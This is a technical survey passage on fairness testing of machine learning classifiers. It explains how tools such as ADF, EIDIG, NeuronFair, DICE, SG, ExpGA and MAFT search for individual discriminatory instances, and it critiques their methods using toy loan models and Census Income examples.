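As published, ADF would search in the wrong direction on some seeds, because Zhang and colleagues define y, the label whose loss ADF raises, as the seed's true label. If the network has misclassified the seed, raising that loss increases the network's confidence in the wrong label and moves the input away from the decision boundary. The method makes sense if y is the network's predicted label, which is how Wang and colleagues define it. Their network for Census Income is 84% accurate, so the choice of definition would affect about one seed in six.

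### Why ADF follows two inputs

Zhang and colleagues explain why attacking x alone until its label flips, then running the flip check, often fails. When x is not yet discriminatory, x and x′ have the same label and may have almost the same output. In that case, a change that moves x across the decision boundary also moves x′ across it, so their labels still agree.

ADF reduces this risk by pairing x with the counterpart whose output is furthest away, moving one unit at a time, and repeating the flip check after every move. The evidence that the pairing helps comes from text classifiers, where ADF's paired search found 22% more discriminatory instances on average than the attack it was based on.

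The toy model approves a loan when income a plus savings b is at least 10 for group 0, or at least 8 for group 1. This rule has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction to follow, so suppose that a network has learned a smooth version. Its approval probability is 1/(1 + e^−(a + b − 9.5)) for group 0 and 1/(1 + e^−(a + b − 7.5)) for group 1. The network approves when this probability exceeds one half, so its labels match the original rules.

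| Input (a, b) | Sum | Approval probability, group 0 | Approval probability, group 1 | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.4% | 2.9% | no |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 2.9% | 18.2% | no |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 18.2% | 62.2% | yes |

At (2, 2) the network rejects both groups. Raising income or savings makes approval more likely for both, so all the gradients are positive and ADF moves to (3, 3). It then moves to (4, 4) for the same reason, and there the network approves only group 1. From any of the 100 combinations of income and savings, ADF reaches the discriminatory band within five moves, whereas a random draw lands in it 19% of the time.

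If the band of discriminatory sums is narrow, both members of the pair can still cross it in the same step. Suppose group 1 needs a sum of 9 instead of 8, so that only a sum of exactly 9 is discriminatory. ADF moves both attributes at once, so the sum changes by two. From (3, 3) it goes to a sum of 8, where the network rejects both groups, and then to 10, where it approves both. It then returns to 8 or keeps increasing the sum, depending on whether it updates the label y, and misses 9 either way.

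### ADF's local phase

In the local phase, ADF already has a discriminatory pair and wants to keep it while changing the other attributes. Both labels must stay as they are, so it prefers attributes that have little effect on the output. For each non-protected attribute i, it computes

weightᵢ = 1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|)

where g and g′ are the gradients at x and x′. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probability of choosing that attribute. ADF picks one attribute, moves it one unit up or down with equal chance, clips the value if necessary, and runs the flip check.

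The global phase uses only the sign of each gradient to move many attributes at once towards a change of label, while the local phase uses only the size to choose and move one attribute that is unlikely to change either label.

Choosing the direction at random is reasonable because a step in either direction often risks changing the network's decision for one of the two inputs. Suppose the network approves x and rejects x′, and higher savings make approval more likely for both. Raising savings then brings x′ closer to approval, while lowering savings brings x closer to rejection.

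Gradients help here only if attributes differ in influence. In the toy model, income and savings have identical gradients, so ADF chooses each half the time and its local phase is the same as a random one. If the model also received a phone digit and ignored it, the digit's gradients would both be zero and its weight would be 1/0, which the published algorithm has no rule for.

The algorithm also does not specify what to do after a failed step. Each new step starts by looking for an x′ with a different label from x, but an input that has just failed the search has no such x′. In Wang and colleagues' version, the search resets x after a failure, while the published version of Aequitas continues from the failed input.

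### A census record, step by step

Zhang and colleagues follow one row of the Census Income data through both phases, with gender as the protected attribute. The row is [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100], where each number codes one attribute and the ninth is gender, with 1 for male. The network gives the same label when gender changes to 0, so the row is not discriminatory. Comparing the two gradients gives the direction vector [0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1].

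The table lists the seven attributes with a nonzero direction. The names of the first four assume the usual order of the census columns.

| Attribute | Seed | Direction | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of employer | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marital status | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Occupation | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Relationship | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | +1 | 41 | 41 |
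| Country of origin | 100 | −1 | 99 | 39 |

One round produces the discriminatory input [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39]. The direction for gender should have been 0, since the algorithm skips protected attributes, but the error has no effect because gender is already at its highest value.

The change of country matters more. The code 100 marks a missing value, and the valid codes end at 39, so clipping turned a gradient step of one unit into a jump of 61. The gradient gives no information about such a jump. The procedure also changes the person's employer type, occupation and relationship, whose codes have no natural order. The example shows that the procedure works, but clipping may have contributed as much to the result as the gradient did.

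In the local phase, ADF computes a probability of changing each attribute of the new pair. Gender gets 0 because it is protected. Weekly hours gets 61% and country of origin 13%, while no other attribute gets more than 7.5%. Marital status gets only 0.2% because it affects the network's output roughly 300 times as strongly per unit as weekly hours does. ADF lowers weekly hours from 41 to 40, which gives another discriminatory instance.

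If the probabilities stayed the same, about three quarters of the steps from this seed would change only weekly hours or country of origin. Many of the instances found would be near-copies of one person, differing in ways that barely affect the network's output. This is why the local phase produces so many instances, and why their number is a poor guide to how many kinds of discrimination ADF has found.

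### The reason given for the same-sign rule

Zhang and colleagues want to make the outputs of x and x′ as different as possible. They reason that the difference between the two gradients is 0 on attributes where the gradients have the same sign. In their view this probably marks a local minimum of the output difference, so changing those attributes is likely to make the outputs differ more.

This reasoning does not hold, because two numbers with the same sign need not be equal. In the smooth toy model, the loss gradient for income at (2, 2) is 0.004 for group 0 and 0.029 for group 1. Because the gradients differ, the gap between the groups' approval probabilities grows from 2.5 points to 15.3 and then 44.0. If the gradients had been equal throughout, the gap would have stayed the same. A difference of zero would not be evidence of a minimum either, since the slope is also zero at a maximum.

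Moving attribute i by a small amount δ changes the loss at x by about δgᵢ and the loss at x′ by about δg′ᵢ, so the gap between them changes by about δ(gᵢ − g′ᵢ). For gradients of a given size, this change is largest when gᵢ and g′ᵢ have opposite signs. Attributes with opposite signs would therefore best suit the stated goal, but the rule excludes them.

Suppose the network rejects both inputs, with approval probabilities of 30% for x and 40% for x′. Raising one attribute by a unit adds 5 points to the probability for x and 10 to that for x′, so two units give 40% and 60%, and the pair becomes discriminatory. Raising another attribute by a unit takes 5 points from x and adds 5 to x′, so three units give 15% and 55%, which is also discriminatory. With this second attribute, the two inputs cannot cross the boundary together, because x moves away from it. ADF would use the first attribute and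 ignore the second. In the Census example, its rule left 6 of the 12 non-protected attributes unchanged.

Wang and colleagues' description of EIDIG gives a better explanation of why the rule works. Moving both inputs in a shared direction lowers the network's confidence in their original label, so both approach the decision boundary. ADF picks the counterpart with the most different output so that the two inputs start at different distances from the boundary, and one is likely to cross first. By this explanation, the rule is a sensible way to reach the boundary, though it does not maximise the difference between the outputs.

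ADF's own version for text does follow the calculation. It changes the word whose gradients at x and x′ differ most.

### EIDIG: momentum and reused gradients

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, none of whom worked on the ADF papers, presented EIDIG in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) to make ADF faster. They report 19% more discriminatory instances and a speedup of 121%. Wang and colleagues, who reproduce the procedure in detail, describe three changes.

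EIDIG's simplest change is to take the gradient of the network's output probability p instead of the gradient of the loss, which saves a step of the backward pass. The usual loss is −log p, whose gradient is −1/p times the gradient of p. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so in a single round the same-sign rule selects the same moves with either.

In the global phase, EIDIG adds *momentum*. It keeps a running total for each of the two inputs and updates it in every round:

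total = 0.5 × previous total + new gradient

EIDIG keeps running totals of the gradients, halving each gradient's weight every round, and the same-sign rule compares these totals. This momentum smooths the search path when successive gradients point in different directions, and it can carry the search past a spot where the current gradient would trap it. EIDIG resets the totals to zero for each seed.

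The search chooses x′ again in every round, taking the counterpart whose output differs most. If the attribute has several values, as age does, that counterpart may change between rounds, so the total for x′ within one seed can add gradients from different counterparts. This cannot happen with a two-valued attribute.

Momentum does not solve the narrow-band problem. When the search starts from (3, 3), income and savings have the same gradient in every round, so they change by the same amount and their sum stays even.

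In the local phase, EIDIG saves time by computing new gradients at most once every five steps. One step changes one attribute by one unit, so the choice probabilities at neighbouring inputs should be similar. For 1,000 steps around a seed, ADF computes up to 1,000 pairs of gradients, while EIDIG computes at most 200. However, Wang and colleagues found that EIDIG's success rate was slightly lower than ADF's and attributed this to the out-of-date gradients.

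### NeuronFair: starting from a hidden layer

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *NeuronFair* that ADF and EIDIG suffer from *vanishing gradients*. Backpropagation multiplies many factors from the output back to the input, and if most of them are small, the resulting gradient can be close to zero. According to the paper, the search then fails or produces very similar inputs.

Small gradients should harm ADF less than this suggests. Its global phase uses only the gradients' signs and its local phase uses only their relative sizes, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor changes nothing. The search does fail if the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen in the networks Zheng and colleagues tested, whose hidden neurons use ReLU, which outputs 0 for any negative input. If every neuron in a layer outputs 0 around the seed, small changes to the input don't change the output.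 This is more likely in a small layer, and one of theirs has only four neurons.

Their remedy is to start the backward pass from a hidden layer, which makes the path to the input shorter. NeuronFair chooses the layer as follows:

1. For many pairs that differ only in the protected attribute, record the activation (output value) of every neuron for both members.
2. Average the absolute difference for each neuron. Zheng and colleagues call this the neuron's activation difference, and they rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
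3. For each layer, plot the percentage of neurons whose activation difference exceeds a threshold, for thresholds from 0 upwards. Choose the layer with the largest area under this curve.
4. Set the threshold where the curve crosses the line y = x. Neurons above it are the *biased neurons*.

In the paper's example, the curve crosses the line at 0.33, where 21 of the layer's 64 neurons (32.81%) lie above the threshold. Setting the outputs of such neurons to zero reduced discrimination, which is some evidence that they contribute to it rather than only responding to the protected attribute.

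NeuronFair then searches for pairs x and x′ to which the biased neurons respond differently. Its loss compares the two sets of activations and replaces ADF's loss in both phases. NeuronFair also includes a random 5% of the layer's neurons (one or two in a layer of 32) and periodically picks new ones to vary the search's target.

NeuronFair also drops the same-sign rule. It adds the two gradients, with some momentum, and moves each attribute according to the sign of the sum. An attribute with gradients of +0.9 and −0.1 would stay unchanged in ADF but increase in NeuronFair. Both inputs receive the same step, so the sum approximates that step's effect on a loss that depends on both inputs.

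The local phase still favours attributes with small gradients, but it turns the reciprocals into probabilities with the softmax function, which exaggerates differences. If the summed gradients of two attributes are 0.01 and 0.02, their reciprocals are 100 and 50. ADF would pick the first attribute twice as often as the second, but softmax makes the odds e⁵⁰ to 1, so the search would practically never move the second attribute. The direction comes from the sign of the gradient and is no longer random.

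Zheng and colleagues report that their global phase found more seeds than ADF's on all eight tasks they tested. The tools differ in the loss, the momentum and the rule for choosing directions, so the result does not show that vanishing gradients caused the difference.

The NeuronFair paper also attributes the method's success to the number of biased neurons it activates. On Census Income with gender protected, NeuronFair's discriminatory instances activated all 24 biased neurons in the chosen layer, compared with 18 for EIDIG and 15 for ADF. This is weak support, since NeuronFair picks those neurons itself and then searches for inputs that affect them.

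NeuronFair can also test image classifiers, whose inputs have no gender column to flip. It trains a second classifier to recognise gender in photographs, then alters the pixels slightly until that classifier's prediction changes. If a face detector's output changes as well, the tool counts the image as discriminatory. But small pixel changes can alter the gender prediction without making the face look like another gender, so the result may show that the detector is fragile rather than discriminatory.

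### More seeds or longer local searches

In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair should divide their effort by giving each tool 100,000 local steps and varying the number of seeds.

| Seeds × steps per seed | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
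| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

Every tool found between 56% and 61% more discriminatory instances when it used five times as many seeds and took a fifth as many steps around each. Long searches around one seed give diminishing returns, which fits the census example, where most steps change the same two attributes. The default of 1,000 steps per seed in ADF and its successors is therefore a poor use of a fixed total number of steps.

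ADF outperforms both of its successors, EIDIG and NeuronFair, in every row. Because the number of seeds and steps is fixed, the comparison doesn't reflect EIDIG's greater speed or NeuronFair's ability to find more seeds. It reflects only how often a local step succeeds, where ADF has the advantage of computing new gradients at every step.

Quan and colleagues do not count the time spent finding seeds, because a global search takes about 10 rounds, compared with 1,000 local steps. This is reasonable for a network that discriminates often. In a repaired network, however, seeds are rare and the global phase can take most of the time. They report that NeuronFair needed 3,324 seconds to produce 148 instances on repaired models. Their own tool takes random steps in the local phase and concentrates on the global phase.

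### DICE: measuring how much discrimination one person faces

The flip check gives a yes or no answer. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that existing tools produce tens of thousands of discriminatory instances without ranking them, so a developer cannot tell which to deal with first. Their tool, DICE, measures how much the outcome for one person depends on the protected attributes.

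DICE runs the network on all m combinations of protected values for the person and looks at the scores instead of the labels. It groups scores that lie within 0.025 of each other and treats each group as one outcome. If there are k groups, with sizes s₁, s₂, … , sₖ, two measures are available:

- the *min-entropy* measure, log₂ k
- the *Shannon* measure, log₂ m − Σ (sᵢ/m) · log₂ sᵢ

Both measures are in bits and equal 0 when every combination gives the same outcome. Monjezi and colleagues illustrate them with four imaginary people and the 16 combinations of two sexes, two races and four age groups.

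| Person | Group sizes | Distinct outcomes | Shannon measure | Min-entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 16 groups of 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.875 | 2.32 |

The older definition distinguishes A from the others but cannot rank B, C and D. The two measures agree on A and B but disagree about C and D. C faces more discrimination than D under the Shannon measure, because the outcome reveals more on average about C's protected attributes. Min-entropy gives the opposite ranking, because D can receive five outcomes and C only four. Monjezi and colleagues prefer min-entropy because they consider it better at revealing subtle cases, so DICE searches for the person with the most distinct outcomes.

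A higher count of outcomes does not always mean more harm. Someone whose scores are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 has five outcomes and 2.3 bits, but the network approves every version of that person. If the scores are 0.05 and 0.95, there are only two outcomes and 1 bit, but whether the person gets the loan depends on the protected attribute. DICE uses the distance between groups only to break ties. The measure can also miss a change of label, because scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can fall in the same group, which gives 0 bits.

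### How DICE searches

DICE also clusters the data, takes a seed and runs a global and a local phase. In each global round, it groups the m scores and picks two inputs whose scores fall in the largest group. It then computes the gradients at both inputs and changes the attributes whose gradients have the same sign, to try to split the largest group and so raise k.

Monjezi and colleagues' own reason for the same-sign rule is that both inputs get the same step, so gradients in opposite directions would cancel out. Their effects do cancel in the average of the two scores, but splitting a group depends on the gap between the scores, where they add up. As with ADF, the rule omits the attributes best suited to the aim.

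DICE starts a local search only after a global round has increased the number of score groups or the distance between them. It then uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to try to widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups. The steps preferentially change attributes with small gradients, to keep the input near the seed. The gap can widen before any label changes, whereas ADF's flip check shows only whether a step succeeded. Monjezi and colleagues credit this objective of widening the gap for DICE's results.

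### What DICE found

Monjezi and colleagues tested DICE on ten datasets, with a six-layer network for each, and averaged the results over ten runs. On Census Income, with sex, race and age all protected (90 combinations), DICE generated about 231,000 test inputs in one hour. The largest number of distinct outcomes for one person rose from 13.5 in the original data to 35.6. They put the maximum possible at about 40 outcomes, or 5.3 bits, because each group of outcomes spans 0.025 of a scale from 0 to 1. Across the ten datasets, the largest number of outcomes for one person rose 3.4-fold on average within a minute of search.

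The DICE paper summarises the Census result as 4.05 of 5.3 bits, or 76%, and describes this as the most that any instance used. The figure looks like an average, because a person with 35.6 outcomes has 5.2 bits and the paper reports that about six inputs reached the full 5.3.

The ranking shortened the list. On seven of the ten datasets, fewer than 50 of the 14,000 or more generated inputs shared the highest score. On the other three, 90, 3,529 and 5,119 inputs tied for the highest score. The largest tie was on Bank Marketing, where age is the only protected attribute and has nine values, so few outcome counts are possible.

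Monjezi and colleagues also compared the tools using the older yes-or-no definition. They protected one attribute at a time and gave each tool 15 minutes. For sex on Census Income, DICE found 79,000 discriminatory instances, against 21,600 for NeuronFair, 18,200 for ADF and 10,400 for Aequitas. On average, 78% of DICE's local steps succeeded, compared with 33% of ADF's. DICE took longer to find its first instance, 1.5 seconds on average, because its global phase searches for a large spread of scores and does not report discriminatory instances.

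### Locating the neurons responsible

NeuronFair looks for biased neurons to guide its search, while DICE looks for them after its search to help a developer repair the network. DICE tests those neurons by intervening on them.

DICE first picks a suspect layer. For each layer, it measures how far the outputs move when only the protected values change, compares this with the largest movement in any earlier layer, and picks the layer with the greatest relative increase. The formula as printed would always select the first layer, because it compares that layer with a value of zero, so the implementation presumably skips the first layer. DICE picked the second layer in seven of the ten networks. NeuronFair had also picked the second hidden layer for Census Income, on a separately trained network with similar layer sizes.

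Within the chosen layer, DICE fixes the output of one neuron at a time, once at an active value and once near zero. It uses only values that keep the network's accuracy within 0.05 of the original. The change in the average number of distinct outcomes is the neuron's causal effect on fairness. Because DICE sets the neuron's value, any difference in the result must come from that neuron, whereas NeuronFair's activation differences show only that a neuron reacts to the protected attribute.

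On Census Income, switching off neuron 15 cut the average number of outcomes from 22.7 to 18.2, and holding neuron 19 active cut it to 18.7. Either change lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85%. The best case was a network that predicts students' results, where holding one neuron active cut the average from 6.4 to 2.3 and lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. On German Credit, adjusting the best single neuron cut the average from 5.1 to 3.5 and accuracy from 100% to 95.6%. In three of the ten networks, DICE found no neuron worth switching off.

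These repairs reduce the number of different scores that one person can receive. Monjezi and colleagues evaluated the repairs by that count, not by the share of people whose label still changes, so a repaired network could flip as many labels as before. Most of the spread also remains. On Census Income, the average test input still received more than 18 different outcomes depending on sex, race and age after either repair.

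## Search without gradients: surrogate models, genetic search and better seeds

An outside auditor cannot compute a network's gradients, and a random forest has no useful ones because its output changes in jumps and is flat in between. Tools for these cases must use the model's outputs to guide the search. Most of them fit a simpler surrogate model to those outputs and search the surrogate instead, so a poor fit can misdirect the search.

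### SG: a decision tree in place of a program path

Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, presented symbolic generation (SG), which adapts dynamic symbolic execution, a method for testing ordinary programs. In dynamic symbolic execution, the tester runs the program once and records the condition at every branch it takes. The tester then negates one condition and gives the changed list of conditions to a constraint solver, which looks for an input that satisfies them all.

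Suppose a program checks whether x + y > 0 and, if so, whether x − y > 0. The input (2, 3) passes the first check and fails the second. If the tester then asks a solver for an input that passes both checks, it might return (3, 2), which runs code that (2, 3) never reached. This method aims for a new path each time, whereas random inputs often repeat the same one.

A neural network has no such list of readable conditions, so SG builds a substitute with LIME, an explainer that generates many variations of one input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model to the results. In SG, the simple model is a decision tree, and the conditions from its root to the leaf containing the input serve as the path.

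The tree is a useful stand-in for a real program path, but it is only approximate and omits conditions that have no effect on the label. Each condition also has a confidence score, which a program's branches lack and which SG uses to decide what to negate. LIME fits a new tree for every input without preserving the conditions it found before. SG skips any set of conditions it has already tried, but if a new tree splits income at 5 where the last one split it at 4, SG will count nearly the same region as new.

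The solver therefore works on the tree, whereas the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* builds its constraints from the network itself.

### SG's priority queue

Like ADF, SG takes its seeds in turn from four clusters of training rows. It puts them in a queue, and then repeatedly removes the highest-ranked input, runs the flip check on it and fits a tree around it. It uses the tree in two ways:

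- In the *directed* search, which runs only if the input is discriminatory, SG negates one low-confidence condition and keeps all the others. Such a condition probably has little effect on the label, so the new input should still be discriminatory.
- In the *undirected* search, SG goes down the path from the top and negates one high-confidence condition at a time. It keeps the conditions above that one and drops those below it. This is likely to change the label and take the search somewhere new.

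SG never negates a condition on a protected attribute. Its directed search serves as the local phase and its undirected search as the global phase, but SG interleaves them. All new inputs go into one queue, where inputs from the directed search rank highest, followed by seeds and then inputs from the undirected search. SG ranks directed inputs from lowest to highest average confidence and undirected inputs from highest to lowest.

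As an example, consider the toy model, where income plus savings must reach 10 for group 0 and 8 for group 1. Suppose the seeds are (3, 3) and (4, 4), both in group 1. Suppose also that SG treats a confidence below 0.5 as low and that the three kinds of input have base ranks of 30, 20 and 10. The trees and confidence scores are invented.

SG first takes (3, 3), which is not discriminatory. Its path is "savings at most 4" (confidence 0.90) and "income at most 5" (0.70). Negating the first condition leaves income free, and the solver returns (0, 5). Keeping the first and negating the second gives (6, 2). SG then takes (4, 4), which is discriminatory. Its path is "savings above 3" (0.95) and "income above 3" (0.45). The directed search negates the income condition and gets (3, 5), and the undirected search negates the savings condition and gets (9, 0). The queue is now:

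| Input | Origin | Rank | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | Directed search from (4, 4) | 30 − 0.70 = 29.30 | yes |
| (9, 0) | Undirected search from (4, 4) | 10 + 0.95 = 10.95 | yes |
| (0, 5) | Undirected search from (3, 3) | 10 + 0.90 = 10.90 | no |
| (6, 2) | Undirected search from (3, 3) | 10 + 0.80 = 10.80 | yes |

SG checks (3, 5) next. Successful directed inputs produce more directed inputs, so the search can stay near one seed for a long time before it returns to the others.

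The solver's result here was lucky. The directed conditions (savings above 3, income at most 3) allow 24 combinations, of which 8 (33%) are discriminatory. A one-unit step from a discriminatory instance succeeds 47% of the time. The condition "savings above 4" alone allows 50 combinations, of which 9 (18%) are discriminatory, no better than a random draw. The toy model's boundary is diagonal, and a tree that splits on one attribute at a time can only approximate it with a stepped boundary.

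The solver may also give any value to an attribute that is not on the path, so the new input can lie far from the original. The tree predicts little about the model at that distance, because LIME fitted it to inputs near the original.

### AFT: sampling from the surrogate

*Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2024) also uses decision trees as a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the one under test. Its tool, AFT, builds the trees and samples paths from them to generate test cases.

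Trees suit this purpose because they make discriminatory pairs easy to find. Two paths that end in different labels contain such a pair if they require different protected values and their other conditions can all be met at once. Suppose a surrogate for the toy model has one path that rejects group 0 applicants with income at most 4, and another that approves group 1 applicants with income and savings both above 3. Both paths allow an income of 4 with savings from 4 to 9, which gives six candidates. Only (4, 4) and (4, 5) are discriminatory in the toy model, since it approves applicants from either group whose income and savings add up to 10 or more.

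A flip check on the real model removes the four false candidates, so this kind of error wastes queries but does not produce false reports. The surrogate can also miss real discrimination, which is worse. If the protected attribute matters in only a few places, the tree may never split on it, and then the surrogate contains no discriminatory pairs to sample.

Something like this may have happened in a later experiment. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) tested a model trained on data about law students, with age as the protected attribute. About 0.09% of the domain was discriminatory. In an hour, AFT and SG found no discriminatory instances, while THEMIS, which samples at random, found 75 and ExpGA, the genetic tool described below, found 18,481. The paper does not explain why AFT and SG found none, but they are the only two of the four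 tools that rely on surrogate trees. AFT found the most instances on five of the other six tasks where the model discriminated.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single tree often fails to capture a complex model such as a deep neural network. They suggest using an ensemble of trees as the surrogate.

AFT replaces the usual two phases with path sampling. Each path covers a region of the domain, so the sampling does not depend on small steps around a seed. AFT counts a discriminatory pair as one instance, according to its code repository (toda-lab's *AFT*), whereas Du and Chen count it as two.

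### ExpGA: explanations to choose seeds, evolution to find more

SG is slow because it calls a solver for every input. When Fan, Wei and colleagues ran it for an hour on a Census Income network with gender as the protected attribute, it generated about 7,000 inputs, compared with 86,000 for Aequitas (*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, 2022). Their tool, ExpGA, uses no solver.

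ExpGA first uses LIME to rank the attributes of each training row by their importance to the model's prediction. It keeps the row as a seed if the protected attribute ranks above a threshold ε. To set ε, Fan and colleagues run LIME on 100 random rows, sort them by the rank of the protected attribute, and use the rank in the 20th row. About a fifth of the rows therefore become seeds. These seeds need not be discriminatory.

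The resulting thresholds are loose. They are 7 on Census Income, which has 13 attributes, and 14 on German Credit, which has 20. A German Credit applicant can therefore become a seed even when twelve attributes matter more than the protected one.

A feature's importance is also an indirect guide to whether changing it will change the label. If the decision threshold is 0.5 and an applicant scores 0.49, changing gender only has to raise the score by 0.02 to change the decision, yet LIME would rank gender low. For another applicant, changing gender may move the score from 0.60 to 0.90, which would rank gender high even though the label stays the same.

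The seeds form the first *population* of a genetic algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. **Fitness.** Give each input x the score |P(x′) − P(x″)|, where x′ and x″ are copies of x with opposite protected values and P is the model's probability for one label.
2. **Selection.** Draw a new population of the same size, choosing each input with probability proportional to its fitness.
3. **Crossover.** Pair inputs at random, with probability 0.9 on tabular data, and swap a run of attribute values between them.
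4. **Mutation.** Replace each non-protected value by a similar one with probability 0.05.
5. **Check.** Compare the labels of x′ and x″ for every input and save the new discriminatory instances.

In the smooth version of the toy model, the two groups' approval probabilities differ by 2.5 percentage points at (2, 2), 15.3 at (3, 3) and 44.0 at (4, 4). From a population of these three inputs, ExpGA draws (4, 4) 71% of the time, (3, 3) 25% and (2, 2) 4%. The population soon shifts towards the discriminatory band, though ExpGA has no information about which direction leads there.

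Crossover lets the search move a long way in one step. If (1, 1) and (7, 7) swap their savings, they become (1, 7) and (7, 1), which are both discriminatory. The same swap can also turn two discriminatory inputs into two non-discriminatory ones, because discrimination depends on the sum of the two attributes and crossover separates them.

The genetic algorithm seems to contribute much more than the choice of seeds. When Fan and colleagues kept the seeds but replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration, success rates never exceeded 6%, compared with an average of about 49% for the full tool on tabular data. Each instance also took six times as long to find.

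The fitness score has the same weakness as the explanations. If changing the protected attribute moves an input's score from 0.55 to 0.95, the fitness is 0.40 although the label stays the same. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the label but gets a fitness of only 0.02. ExpGA may therefore miss regions where the protected attribute has a small effect close to the decision boundary.

The published check also compares only one pair of protected values. This covers every possible change when gender is coded as two values, but for age it could miss an applicant whose label changes only between two other ages.

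For text, ExpGA uses a graph of word relations to find words linked to a protected attribute. It builds a separate population from each seed by replacing 20 of the seed's words with similar ones, because sentences differ in length and swapping words between them would break the grammar.

The black-box framework in *Cobweb* also uses a genetic algorithm but does not rely on preset seeds. It spreads its first population evenly across the input space, because searches around given seeds tend to leave much of that space unexplored.

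### I&D: starting from known discriminatory instances

Most tools start from training rows or random inputs, few of which are discriminatory. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* presents a method called I&D that finds better starting points and passes them to Aequitas, SG, ADF or EIDIG. It works as follows:

1. Copy the training data and change the protected attribute in every row. A two-valued attribute flips, and any other attribute gets a random value from its range. The outcomes stay the same.
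2. Train a second model on the changed data, with the same structure and settings as the original. The paper calls it the *chiral* model, after objects that differ from their mirror image.
3. Run both models on every row and pick out the rows on which they disagree.
4. Run the flip check on those rows with the original model and keep the discriminatory ones.

The chiral version of the toy model would reverse the groups, so group 0 needs a sum of 8 and group 1 needs 10. The original rejects (4, 4) in group 0, while the chiral model approves it. Here the two models disagree exactly on the discriminatory band.

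However, it is unclear what the second model adds. When the attribute has two values, the chiral model's output for a person approximates the original model's output for the same person with the attribute flipped. The tester can get that output exactly by running the original model once more. Checking all 48,842 rows of Census Income by flipping gender takes 97,684 model runs, which is less computation than training another network. This check would also find every discriminatory row, while the chiral model can miss some because two trained networks never match perfectly.

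For an attribute with many values, such as age, random replacement turns the attribute into something close to noise, so the chiral model learns mostly to ignore it. The chiral model's disagreements with the original model then show where age mattered to the original. Disagreement is a reasonable filter when a full flip check takes 90 runs per row, though checking every row directly still takes little compute on a fast model.

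The second half of I&D, which spreads the seeds, does not have this problem. It uses SHAP, an explanation method that divides a prediction among the attributes. The shares add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. In the paper's example, a decision tree predicts 0 for a man and 1 for a woman who differ only in gender. Gender's share is −0.047 for the man and 0.181 for the woman, a difference of 0.228. The other 0.772 of the difference between the predictions comes from changes in the shares of other attributes, because the tree combines them with gender.

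I&D groups the discriminatory instances by their SHAP values and takes seeds from each group in turn. Unlike ADF, which groups people with similar attributes, it groups people whose predictions have similar explanations. Two applicants with very different jobs can fall in the same group if each attribute contributes similarly to their predictions.

I&D changes only the seeds. Because every I&D seed is already discriminatory, ADF takes no gradient steps in its global phase before starting the local phase. How widely the search spreads then depends on the training data, and regions without training rows get no seeds. On average, the tools found 1.68 times as many instances with I&D seeds as with their own.

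### MAFT: estimating the gradient from outputs

MAFT, by Wang and colleagues, keeps EIDIG's global and local phases, including the momentum and the reuse of gradients, and replaces only the gradient calculation. To estimate the gradient for attribute i, it raises that attribute by a small amount h and measures how much the output changes:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here f is the model's predicted probability, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 for attribute i and 0 for the others. Wang and colleagues illustrate the formula with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² at the point (2, 3), with h = 0.001. The estimate for x₁ is (2.001² − 2²)/0.001 = 4.001, and the estimate for x₂ is 6.001, compared with a true gradient of (4, 6). The error shrinks in proportion to h.

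Wang and colleagues tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10 and found that MAFT did worse than ADF when h was 10⁻⁶ or less, probably because of rounding. Neural networks usually store numbers with 32 bits, and at that precision 40 + 0.000001 is still 40, so the output does not change and the estimate is zero. Results were stable for values above 10⁻⁵, although the success rate fell at 10. Wang and colleagues recommend h = 1.

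With h = 1 the estimate is no longer close to the true gradient, but it may suit the search better. The table compares the estimate with the true gradient for income at (2, 2) in the smooth toy model.

| | Probability at (2, 2) | Probability at (3, 2) | Estimate with h = 1 | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0110 | 0.0069 | 0.0041 |
| Group 1 | 0.0293 | 0.0759 | 0.0465 | 0.0285 |

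The estimates are about 1.7 times too large, but they have the right signs, and the figures for savings are the same as those for income, so MAFT makes the same moves as it would with the true gradient. The search also moves in steps of one unit, and the estimate measures exactly the effect of a step of +1. It is a less reliable guide to a step of −1, which can have a different effect on a curved function.

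Wang and colleagues checked the estimates against real gradients on 14 tasks. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.8 on most tasks.

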